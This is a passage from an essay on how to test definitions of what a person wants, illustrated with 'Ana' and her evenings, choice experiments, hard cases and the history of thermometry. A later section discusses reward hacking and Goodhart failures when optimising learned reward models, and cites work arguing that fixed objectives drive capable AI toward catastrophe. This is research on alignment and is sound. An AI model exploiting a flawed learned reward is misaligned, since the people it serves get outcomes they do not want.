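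A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. Twenty ways of spending an evening make 190 pairs. If Ana has a 98% chance of accepting each ranking, independently of the others, the chance that she accepts all 190 is about 2%. Even a very good function will therefore almost certainly include a ranking she rejects. If she responds to a summary of the function with a quick "yes, that's me", this mostly shows that she liked the summary. The investigator has to show her a sample of the rankings and count how many she accepts.

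A person can endorse a definition without endorsing its result. For example, Ana might agree that people should judge her by her plans, but dislike the utility function that B returns.

### Savage's second thoughts

The classic case of someone correcting his own choices is that of the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern theory of expected utility. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical gambles to him. In a standard version, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize:

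| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safe option | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First question, risky option | 0 | $5m | $1m |
| Second question, safe option | $1m | $1m | 0 |
| Second question, risky option | 0 | $5m | 0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first question and the risky one in the second. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each question, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes, so under the principle they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two questions are identical. Savage made the same choices, then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

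Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked whether other people would do the same. In their first experiment, 29 participants answered questions like these, read an argument for the answer they had not given, and chose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern, though the choices were hypothetical and the sample was small. In the second experiment, reviewed in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), participants read arguments for both sides before they chose. They rated the argument against the principle as more compelling, yet in the Allais problem most chose as the principle requires. People can endorse an argument without acting on it, so the investigator has to record Ana's verdict on the reasons separately from her verdict on the choice.

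### Letting people choose the rule

When an experimenter writes the arguments, those for one side may be stronger. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) used no such arguments. Its 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first saw rules drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes up to $30. For each rule, they decided, with real money at stake, whether to let it make a later choice for them or to choose for themselves. There were six standard rules, including transitivity and independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. Each also had a deliberately bad opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A".

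About 85% of participants let a standard rule choose for them, and about 10% let a reversed rule do so. They then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had picked a rule broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had not picked it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

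| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases people changed something but stayed inconsistent, or changed both. The first row supports Savage, since people who settled a conflict usually kept the rule. The last two rows come from a follow-up with 500 people and are evidence against him on independence, the rule closest to his own, because people revised their choices to fit the reversed rule as often as to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier answers online. Even so, the 31% is no evidence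 that people regard breaking independence as a mistake, and the study could not have shown this without testing the reversed rule.

### Showing people the same choice twice

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices between retirement investments, without stating any rules. They showed each choice in several forms, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same overall chances. In one case, 25% of participants chose an option in the two-stage form and 43% chose it in the single-gamble form. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether the two situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. About half of the screens with this question were placebos, which showed pairs of answers that already agreed.

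The most complete results concern the 237 students who came back two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs so that the choices agreed, but changed only 1.9% of the placebos, so being asked was not enough to make them change their minds. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%. But students broke one rule about as often at the end (14.2% of the time) as at the start (13.9%). Under that rule, a choice at a fork should not depend on whether it is part of a plan in which the person has already turned down a safe investment. The students may have cared about what they had given up, though the pattern did not fit the model of such feelings that Benjamin and colleagues tried.

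Students also gave reasons for revising their choices. For 45.7% of revisions they said that they had made a mistake, and for 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as endorsements of the rule, because they think deliberation helped the students who gave the second answer to understand their preferences. But taken literally, the second answer means that the procedure changed the preferences it was supposed to measure.

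If reflection uncovers wants that students already had, their revised choices should agree from one session to the next more than their first answers did. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, a small gain compared with the fall in inconsistencies. Much of the improvement was in consistency within a session, and some students seem to have become consistent in a different way each time.

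### A procedure for Ana

These designs suggest how the investigator might test whether Ana endorses A or B. He has to show her patterns in her behavior, because noisy choice makes a single evening on the phone compatible with B.

1. He lists the comparisons in which a function and her choices disagree, and mixes in about as many in which they agree.
2. He shows each one in neutral words: "You picked the phone on 50 of 100 evenings. This function puts the phone last." He does the same for A and her plans.
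3. He adds one reason for each side, of equal length and in random order. A defender of A writes one and a defender of B the other.
4. Ana may change what she would choose, reject the function's ranking, do both or leave the conflict. She then says why, and "I don't mind which" and "I'm tired" are among the possible answers.
5. He repeats the procedure some weeks later, at a different time of day and with somebody else asking the questions.

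The researcher should report the share of conflicts that the participant settled each way, next to the share of agreeing pairs that she changed. If she revises 40% of the conflicts and 35% of the agreeing pairs, she is mostly changing her answers because he asked.

### People who keep the "irrational" choice

Savage is the ideal example for Kosoy's argument that people drop irrational behaviour once they recognise it as irrational, so it was never part of their preferences. The experiments show two problems with using this as a general test.

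People sometimes revise a good choice into a worse one. One of the reversed rules told participants to take the lottery with the lower chance of every good prize. Participants' choices conflicted with this rule in 16 cases, and in seven of them the participants switched from the better lottery to the worse one. If every revision corrected a mistake, these participants would have been wrong to want more money. A revision is therefore good evidence of what a person wants only if the person would not have made the opposite revision just as readily.

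Second, many people learn about the conflict and do not act differently. Some are tired. In a version of the Nielsen and Rehbeck experiment that charged participants $1 to make their own choice, and so led to more conflicts, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Others are indifferent, which was the reason for 24.9% of the Cornell students' refusals to revise. But in 56.8% of refusals, the students said that the two situations really were different. By Kosoy's reasoning, their choices should count as preferences. Someone who studies the ticket table and still wants the certain million in the first question and the gamble in the second cares about something that a function of money alone leaves out. A defender of expected utility can add it by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The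 choices then fit a utility function, but if the investigator may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks odd, any choice can be made to fit one.

Ana is a third kind of case. Savage changed his answer as soon as he understood the table. Ana has known for years how she spends her evenings and calls the habit irrational, but she continues. Kosoy's argument relies on people changing their behaviour once they recognise it as irrational, which Ana has not done.

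Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (*When Are Decisions Improvable?*, 2026) distinguish three errors a person can make in choosing, which are misunderstanding the options, failing to find the best one, and pursuing the wrong objective. Researchers can detect a misunderstanding fairly easily by checking what the person believed. But Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who understood the options and chose well by their own standard should have had a different standard. Savage either misunderstood his options or failed to find the best one. The dispute between A and B is about the third kind of error, so the experiments on gambles give only limited support for using Ana's endorsement to settle it.

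A person can also doubt a choice without thinking it was a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and found that low confidence in a choice often meant that the person feared a bad outcome or cared little which option they got. Using low confidence to identify errors also suggested that people were wrong to accept small gambles, whereas riskless tasks like Oprea's suggested that they were wrong to turn them down. If Ana says "I'm not sure about that evening", the investigator has to ask what she is unsure of.

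### Order, advisers and flattery

An endorsement is a choice, so whatever distorts choices can distort it. The rise from 33% to 65% is an effect of order, since the same person would probably have settled a conflict that came late if it had come first. The wording of the question can also affect the answer, as it can for any stated preference.

The person who explains the conflict can also influence the answer. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives read arguments for and against the principles of decision theory, discussed the principles with them for about half an hour, and let them revise their choices. Most of their choices fitted the principles, either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered the executives, and left the discussion out of their own experiments. To check for this influence directly, a researcher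 could give Ana two advisers in random order, one who believes A and one who believes B. If she ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last, she has endorsed neither A nor B.

Flattery is harder to detect. Ana may accept B because it describes a sociable, hard-working woman, while A describes someone who would rather look at her phone. As with the reversed rules, the investigator can show her a decoy, here a flattering function that he knows to be wrong. It might rank volunteering first, though she has never chosen or planned an evening of it. If she accepts the decoy as readily as B, her acceptance of B is weak evidence that B is right. Suppose she would accept B 90% of the time if it is right, and 60% of the time if it is wrong but flattering. Her acceptance then raises the probability that B is right from 20% to only 27%. Asking about an unflattering implication works better. B implies that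 she would rather work than be on her phone even when nobody would ever know, and someone who accepts B because it flatters her may hesitate at that.

### What a better-informed Ana would want

Benjamin and colleagues justify their procedure on the grounds that reconsidered choices come closer to what a person would want with full deliberation and no errors of reasoning. They cite Peter Railton (1986), who holds that what is good for a person is what a fully and vividly informed version of that person, free of errors, would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make things worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed person would want their actual self to want, rather than what the informed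 person wants, because the two are in different situations. For example, a book might do the actual Ana a lot of good but be of no use to an Ana who knew everything.

David Sobel (1994) objects that nobody could have all the information at once. To compare whole lives, the informed person has to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Somebody who has lived in a modern city can't find out what it is like to grow up in an Amish community unaware of the alternatives. She could live the lives one after another and forget each before the next, but she would have to recover her memories to compare them, and the order in which she recovered them might affect her verdict.

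Connie Rosati (1995) asks why a person should accept the verdict of her fully informed self. What someone can appreciate depends on her character, and learning everything would change that character. If the informed Ana is more patient, more detached and bored by the people Ana loves, Ana can fairly reply that the verdict is another woman's opinion. One answer is to require that Ana accept the conditions under which her informed self judges. That makes the verdict hers again, but it also makes it depend on the judgment of the poorly informed Ana, which the account was meant to improve on.

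Both objections apply to the experiment as well as to the ideal. A little more information can move someone further from the verdict they would reach with all of it. Suppose Ana learns that evenings on the phone shorten her sleep by half an hour, and she turns against them. She might not have done so had she also known that evenings with friends shorten it by two hours. Benjamin and colleagues recognise this problem and report no sign that choices moved first one way and then back. However, each of their sessions lasted about an hour and concerned simple gambles with all the facts on the screen. Choices may be more likely to move back and forth when people spend an hour reflecting on how to spend their evenings.

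### Consistency is too easy to reach

Ana would reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium if she revised her wants until they stopped conflicting with one another and with her wishes about them. Armstrong rejects this as a sufficient test in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), because very simple preferences reach equilibrium most easily. A person who is indifferent to everything, and content to be so, has no conflicts left, and neither does a person who wants only to work. Each time Ana drops a want to remove a conflict, she becomes more consistent but may lose something she cared about. Armstrong thinks this loss matters more than any gain in elegance, so his own synthesis is deliberately messy.

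He adds that if many people with very different preferences ended up in the same equilibrium, the process would have discarded most of what it started with. So besides checking whether one person reaches the same result by different routes, the investigator can compare results across people. Ana and her sister need not agree after reflecting separately, and if everyone who goes through the procedure ends up with the same function, the investigator should suspect the procedure. They may all have discovered the same truth about evenings, but the investigator would want to see which wants each person gave up and whether they miss them a month later.

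### When prediction and endorsement disagree

Suppose that Ana completes the procedure and endorses B, although A predicts her choices in the moment far better (a log loss of 1.03 against 1.55). The investigator can first try to remove the conflict by adding the pull of a phone within reach to B's choice model. B then predicts her evenings as well as A does, and the remaining question is whether that pull is part of what she wants. Her endorsement is evidence about this, provided that the definition is meant to capture what she would stand by on reflection.

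He should then check how stable her endorsement is. If she endorses B at noon and A at nine, he should treat neither as endorsed and report both verdicts with their times. If she endorses B at both hours, to different people, and rejects the flattering decoy, he has better grounds for treating the pull as an error. If she also leaves the phone in another room without anyone suggesting it, that is further evidence for B. If she never does, although she easily could, that is some evidence against B.

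Sometimes somebody has to act before the question is settled. Rescale each function so that its worst evening scores 0 and its best scores 1, and suppose that an app can do one of three things:

| What the app does | Phone / friends / work | Average under A | Average under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Reminds her of her plan | 30 / 45 / 25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
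| Holds her to her plan | 10 / 60 / 30 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The effect of the reminder is invented. The reminder scores 0.13 below the best of the three options if A is right and 0.18 below if B is right, while each of the others could score more than a quarter of the scale below the best, depending on which function is Ana's. This comparison depends on the rescaling, because the data don't show that the distance from worst to best is equally large under A and B. The reminder also has an advantage that the averages don't include. Ana can ignore it, so the investigator can learn from how often she does and whether she later asks the app to stop. He couldn't collect that evidence if the app had locked the phone away.

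## Try the definition on hard cases

Definitions A and B disagree about the phone, but they would rank most of Ana's wants the same way. Both would put a hot meal above food poisoning, for example. If two definitions agree on 95 of every 100 everyday comparisons, a random sample of 100 contains about five that could separate them, and ordinary noise in Ana's answers could hide the difference. An investigator learns more by choosing cases where the definitions disagree.

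A researcher can build a hard case by taking a definition's normative assumption and imagining someone for whom it is false. Kosoy's formulas assume that wants are simpler to describe than mistakes, so he looks for someone with a complicated want and a simple mistake, such as a composer who bites her nails. He writes down what each definition returns and keeps the case only if the answers differ.

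### Things that want nothing

The tester knows the right answer for an agent he built, because he chose its goal, and for a rock, because it has no goal. If a definition returns a detailed utility function for a rock, then getting one for Ana is no evidence that she wants anything. A definition can easily fail this test. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that we can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

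Definition A assigns no utilities to the rock, which never chooses between options. For a die that picks Ana's evenings, it correctly assigns equal utilities to the three options, apart from sampling error. A thermostat is a harder case because A assigns it utilities just as it does for Ana, without distinguishing the two kinds of thing. If the thermostat sets the heater correctly 99 times in 100, A puts the utility of the correct setting ln 99 ≈ 4.6 above that of the wrong one.

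Kosoy's formulas measure how much of an agent something is, but they disagree about the thermostat. Suppose it sets the heater correctly at all of 100 readings. If every sequence of settings is equally likely, a random policy does as well once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, so the fit is worth 100 bits. If the goal takes 15 bits to describe, the earlier formula subtracts them and gives a score of 85. The best candidate for Ana had a fit of 32 bits before subtracting its length, so this formula rates the thermostat as much more of an agent than Ana. The later measure, g₀, gives the thermostat a low score because it can't exceed the length of the thermostat's own program, which is short. Kosoy also conjectures that behaviour generated at random by a short program will on average score low. If so, we should expect the die to score low too.

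*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for behaviour. A "device" is a rule linking circumstances to actions. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action towards it. The paper gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half and updates on the behaviour. It tests this on a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal, and classifies some of the triangle's paths as a device's and others as an agent's.

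Under their formulas, whether the triangle counts as an agent depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps straight to the red balloon. The agent explanations together give this path a probability of about 1/44, and the device explanations give it 1/880, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 95%. If it instead takes ten steps across empty cells, away from all four balloons, the probability that it is a device is above 97%. But if the tester adds a fifth goal, "reach the right-hand wall", the probability that the triangle taking those same ten steps is an agent becomes 84%.

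A falling stone could likewise be described as wanting to reach the ground. Orseau and colleagues reply that this goal doesn't explain the curve of the stone's path, while Newton's laws predict it directly. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness is only a measure of how well a model fits a system, and so can't be objective. This is a reason to repeat each control with several lists of goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

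Armstrong's and Sotala's definitions easily pass these controls, since a rock has neither mental models nor feelings. A harder control for them would be an actor rehearsing the part of a miser. The actor vividly compares riches with poverty and may feel the difference, but the wants are the character's.

### People who do what they don't want

The main candidate definitions give different results for four invented people. Leo smokes twenty cigarettes a day, gets little pleasure from them and has tried to quit four times. Mira eats a poisonous mushroom, thinking it is a chanterelle. A shopkeeper hands the money in his till to a man with a gun. Tom has a job offer abroad and a sick father at home, and he has accepted the offer and then withdrawn three times.

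| | Leo | Mira | Shopkeeper | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in the moment (A) | Wants to smoke | Wants the poisonous mushroom | Wants the robber to have the money | Values both options equally |
| Kosoy's g₀ | Probably wants to smoke, since the habit is short to describe | Wants a good meal, if the investigator supplies her belief | Wants to stay alive and keep his money | Unclear, since neither goal fits well |
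| Armstrong's synthesis | Depends on how far his wish to quit outweighs the craving | Wants a good meal | Would rather lose money than be shot | Wants whichever has the larger total weight |
| Extrapolation | Wants to stop, if reflection adds self-control | Would leave the mushroom alone | Wants to stay alive, and to keep the money if the gun is empty | Wants one of them, if reflection settles it |
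| Sotala's affect | Ranks smoking low | Likes chanterelles | Dislikes the loss, and fears death more | Depends on the order in which he considers them |

A's absurd-looking answers for Mira and the shopkeeper mostly become sensible when the investigator describes the options as each person saw them. The shopkeeper chose between losing the money and risking his life, and Mira chose what she believed was a chanterelle. Constant coercion is harder to handle. If someone praises a dictator every day because the police are listening, the investigator observes only choices made under that threat and needs to know what the person would do without it.

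Suppose Sam, like Leo, smokes twenty cigarettes a day, but is happy to. They have the same desire for cigarettes, but Leo wishes he didn't have it and Sam is content to keep it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such wishes about one's own desires second-order desires. A definition that takes only their cigarette purchases as input must return the same function for both, so if they want different things, it is wrong about at least one of them. More purchase data won't distinguish them, but offering them a pill that removes the craving might, if Leo takes it and Sam refuses.

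Definition A gives Tom's two options the same utility, as it would for a man who didn't care which he got. Suppose an extra €500 is worth half a point of utility to both men. Noisy-rational choice with σ = 1 predicts that adding it to the job offer would raise each man's chance of accepting from 50% to 62%. If the indifferent man responds like this and Tom stays at 50%, then it was wrong to describe Tom's options as equal, and perhaps no single number describes how they compare for him.

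### Features that used to go together

A definition can also fail when two features that always occurred together stop doing so. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for this failure. In its introductory example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could infer that the patient values having a say in treatment, or that the patient likes family doctors.

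In the benchmark, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers the option with a certain value and a certain surface feature, such as justice and a formal style. The model then predicts which option the user would pick in a new question, where one option has the usual value and the other has the usual surface feature. The benchmark covers 400 combinations of values, features and settings, with ten such questions for each combination at each number of example choices.

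Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 predicted that the user would choose the option with their usual value 30% of the time on average, and each did so significantly less than half the time. Extra examples made no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate varied by value, from well below 30% for some to 51% for tradition.

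The examples fit both readings perfectly, so they can't show whether the user cares about justice or formality. The score therefore measures which value a model assumes, and is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and call the perfect overlap a worst case. Models may also be better at this now. The same design can still be used to test any utility definition. If all Ana's evenings with friends were also evenings out of the house, her choices don't show whether she wanted company or wanted to go out. The investigator can use each definition to rank an evening with friends at her flat against an evening alone at the cinema, and then offer her the choice. A definition that favours short descriptions may pick "going out" simply because it is shorter.

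### Searching for the highest score

Besides imagining hard cases, a tester can have a computer search for the outcomes that a utility function scores highest. These may not be what the person wants. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, illustrates the problem with the story of a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny useless ones, and when they rewarded total weight, it made heavy lumps. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

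Suppose that an app draws several proposals for Ana's evening and offers her the one with the highest score. The score is 0.6 times how good the evening would be for her, plus 0.4 if messages from friends arrive all evening. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an example of this form, with the same weights and a bad option that turns up 2% of the time. Here are invented values for Ana:

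| Proposal | How often it comes up | How good it is for Ana | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with a close friend | 49% | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Drinks with colleagues | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| A group chat with forty people | 2% | 0.2 | 0.52 |

The score is positively correlated with how good the proposals are, so a test on random proposals would favour the function. Searching more widely gives these averages:

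| Proposals searched | Score of the one chosen | How good it is for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A little searching helps Ana, but a lot nearly always finds the group chat. The same rise and fall occurs in real systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it in 2023 when they optimised against learned models of human preference. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), choosing the best candidate by a learned score worked best with about 512 candidates, and true quality fell to 0.10 with 2,048. When candidates were instead chosen by a check that executes each one, quality kept improving, up to 0.83, so the learned score caused the decline, not the searching.

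According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), hard optimisation stays useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. As extreme errors become more common, hard optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

Wentworth wants definitions that hold up however hard someone searches for ways around them, which he calls "True Names". In his security example, an engineer ensures that the radio signal leaking from a device has zero correlation with the secrets inside, but a clever adversary recovers the secrets from subtler statistical patterns. If the signal has zero mutual information with the secrets, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other, no adversary can recover them from it. The "acid test" of a definition is to show, by experiment and by proof, that whatever fits it also has the other properties people expect of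 the concept, which nobody has done for wanting.

A commenter objected that no finite sample can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that approximation is harmless if it holds everywhere. Suppose a function is never more than 0.05 from Ana's true utility. It might overrate the evening it ranks first by 0.05 and underrate her best evening by 0.05, so she loses at most 0.1 in utility by following it. A Goodhart failure requires a large error somewhere, like the 0.32 by which the score overrates the group chat. The average error over ordinary evenings is weak evidence about this, because the errors that matter may be on the evenings the score rates highest.

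Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that such errors are almost unavoidable for a sufficiently capable AI. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective that scores outcomes tends to end in catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. In their model, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. Ana's 200 choices among three options carry at most 317 bits (200 × log₂ 3), and no definition can extract more from them about what sets her apart from other people. The theorem assumes, among other things, that most outcomes are of little value to the designer, but it is a good reason to distrust a utility function on the outcomes it scores highest.

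Learned rewards can also fail in a way that ordinary testing misses. Many systems learn a reward from human comparisons while training an agent on it, and developers then judge the reward by how well that agent behaves. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) instead froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In a simulation of a running robot, giving the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons improved its own performance but made the new agents worse. With the extra training, the comparisons came mostly from good runs, so they gave little information about bad ones, where every new agent starts.

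In a simpler world with two rooms, agents were supposed to stay in the inner one. The original agents rarely left it, so there was little data to constrain the learned reward outside. Some new agents found spurious high rewards there and earned almost nothing by the true standard. Averaging five learned rewards solved the problem in that world. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helped in these small simulations with artificial preferences may not help at a larger scale.

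In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed reward written by a person. They train an agent on it, ask for comparisons between that agent's behaviour and a safe alternative, and learn a correction. On simulated tasks designed to expose reward hacking, this method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, and needed far fewer comparisons. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) likewise uses a limited number of true judgements to correct the learned reward before optimising it.

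The investigator can generate thousands of possible evenings for Ana, take the ten that the function scores highest and ten at random, and ask her to compare them without telling her which are which. If the top ten get worse as he widens the search, the function is failing. She should also live through some of them, because the search can find evenings that look good to her but aren't.

### What to do when a case fails

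A failed case has three possible consequences. The investigator can reject the definition, amend it, or keep it and accept the surprising verdict.

Rejecting the definition is right when the bad verdict follows from the normative assumption itself. If Leo and Sam want different things, no adjustment of σ will fix a definition that takes only purchases as input. Amending the definition is right when the fault lies in a part that the defender could have set differently all along, such as the description of the shopkeeper's options. Some amendments that look technical bring in new assumptions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure by which something that minimises a utility function can be just as goal-directed as something that maximises it. It mentions the fix of making the measure negative for anything that does worse than random, which brings in the assumption that creatures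 mostly pursue what they want.

Accepting a surprising result is reasonable when the definition has done well on other cases and there is an independent explanation of why the judgement went wrong. Savage did this when he decided that his own choices were mistaken and kept his principle. But if a defender accepts every surprising result, no case can refute the definition.

Repeatedly amending the definition has the same effect. Ten added clauses can fix ten failures, but the result may be right about only those ten cases. To prevent this, the investigator can collect forty cases at the start, with verdicts from people who don't know what the definitions return. He uses twenty to improve the definition and seals the other twenty for testing. If each case has two possible answers, guessing gets 15 or more of the sealed twenty right only about 2% of the time, so he could set the pass mark at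 15. Once he has amended the definition in response to a sealed case, that case no longer counts as a test, and he needs a new one. He should also report the number of amendments.

### Who judges the cases

Each verdict in the sealed set is somebody's intuition. The best evidence here on how reliable such intuitions are comes from checks Ashkinaze and colleagues ran on their benchmark. When people sorted deep values from shallow preferences, they matched the researchers' labels 70% of the time, excluding neutral ratings. The figure was 90% for the twenty shallow preferences the researchers kept, but they had chosen those partly because people rated them as shallow, so some of the improvement was guaranteed. When participants learned which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice, they gave the expected answer 91% of the time. When they matched each option to its stated value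 and feature, they were right 98% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with the designers on fairly clear questions, and agreement is probably lower on hard cases. If two people are each right 70% of the time, independently, they agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A perfect definition would reach the pass mark of 15 out of 20 only 42% of the time with one such judge, and about 91% of the time with the majority verdict of five, if their errors are independent. But Armstrong and Mindermann noted that American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently, so five judges from one country could share a mistake.

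The investigator should therefore have several judges from different backgrounds rate every case before he tests any definition, and have some of them rate the cases again a month later. If the judges split three to two on whether Leo wants to smoke, the investigator should leave that case out of the score and report the split.

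## Whether any test avoids assuming the answer

Sealing twenty hard cases stops the investigator from fitting his definition to them, but the verdicts still come from judges with their own views of what Leo or Ana wants. Tests in general have this problem. To score a definition, the investigator compares the function it returns for Ana with what Ana wants, and any procedure that works out what she wants from facts about her is itself a utility definition. A score for B therefore measures how far B agrees with another definition, which also needs testing. That is why the choice of which evenings to predict decided whether A or B won the prediction test.

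The investigator can end the series by accepting some verdict without a test. How much this assumes depends on the verdict. Accepting that Ana would rather have a hot meal than food poisoning assumes little, because defenders of A and B will both agree, and it counts against any definition that implies otherwise. But if he accepts that Ana wants what she plans, he has assumed B.

### What each test takes for granted

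| Test | What the tester takes for granted | What the test can refute anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Whether choices fix one function | How Ana's wants lead to her choices | The claim that her choices alone fix it |
| Stability | Which changes ought not to matter | A definition whose ranking moves when its own defender says it should not |
| Recovery from built agents | That Ana's wants and errors resemble a built agent's | The claim that the definition works for every agent it covers |
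| Prediction | That the held-out choices show what she wants | The utilities and the choice model together, as a forecast |
| Stated preferences | That she knows what she wants and says so | The claim that her words will match the function |
| Independent methods | That the methods measure the same thing | The claim that the methods are interchangeable |
| Endorsement | That her considered verdict has authority | The claim that she would accept the function |
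| Hard cases | That the judges are right | A definition that gives no answer, or one that its own defender rejects |

Each entry in the last column is a claim someone made about the definition, so the tester can refute it without taking a view on what Ana wants. If a defender says only that Ana wants whatever the formula returns, the tester has no such claim to refute. This is another reason to have defenders write down in advance what would count against their definitions.

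### Regnault's thermometers

Physicists once had the same problem with temperature. They could see how far the liquid had risen in a tube, but they needed a law to convert that height into a temperature, and they could not check the law without already knowing the temperature. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, as NYU's lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature* explain. In Ana's case, the counts of her evenings correspond to the height of the liquid, and the definition corresponds to the law.

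The choice of law made a difference. These three thermometers agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and disagree in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperature by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the mixture should be. When the calculation gave 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury as the closest. But he had assumed that warming water by five degrees takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. The accuracy of De Luc's score for each thermometer therefore depended on his theory of heat, just as the accuracy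 of a score for B depends on the tester's idea of what Ana wants.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of crystal read 360.5 and one made with ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault therefore used air instead of mercury for high temperatures.

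Regnault did make one assumption, which Chang calls the principle of single value: a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Neither logic nor experiment can prove this, but it is much weaker than De Luc's assumption about water. Regnault also used mercury thermometers to build his air thermometer, although he had shown that they were unreliable. This was harmless because the mercury thermometers measured only the temperature of a little air in thin tubes, in a range where mercury did reasonably well, and because he judged the finished instruments by whether they agreed with one another.

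Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, stresses that Regnault showed the air thermometer was consistent but did not prove it was correct. There was always another feature to vary, so somebody had to judge when the readings agreed well enough.

### The same test on Ana

The equivalent test for a utility definition is to apply it in two ways that its defender considers the same and see whether the results agree. Suppose the investigator leaves Ana's phone beside her on half of her 100 evenings, chosen by coin toss, and puts it in the next room on the other half.

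| | Phone | Friends | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks with the phone beside her | 35 | 9 | 6 |
| Utility under A | 1.76 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Picks with the phone in the next room | 15 | 21 | 14 |
| Utility under A | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0 |

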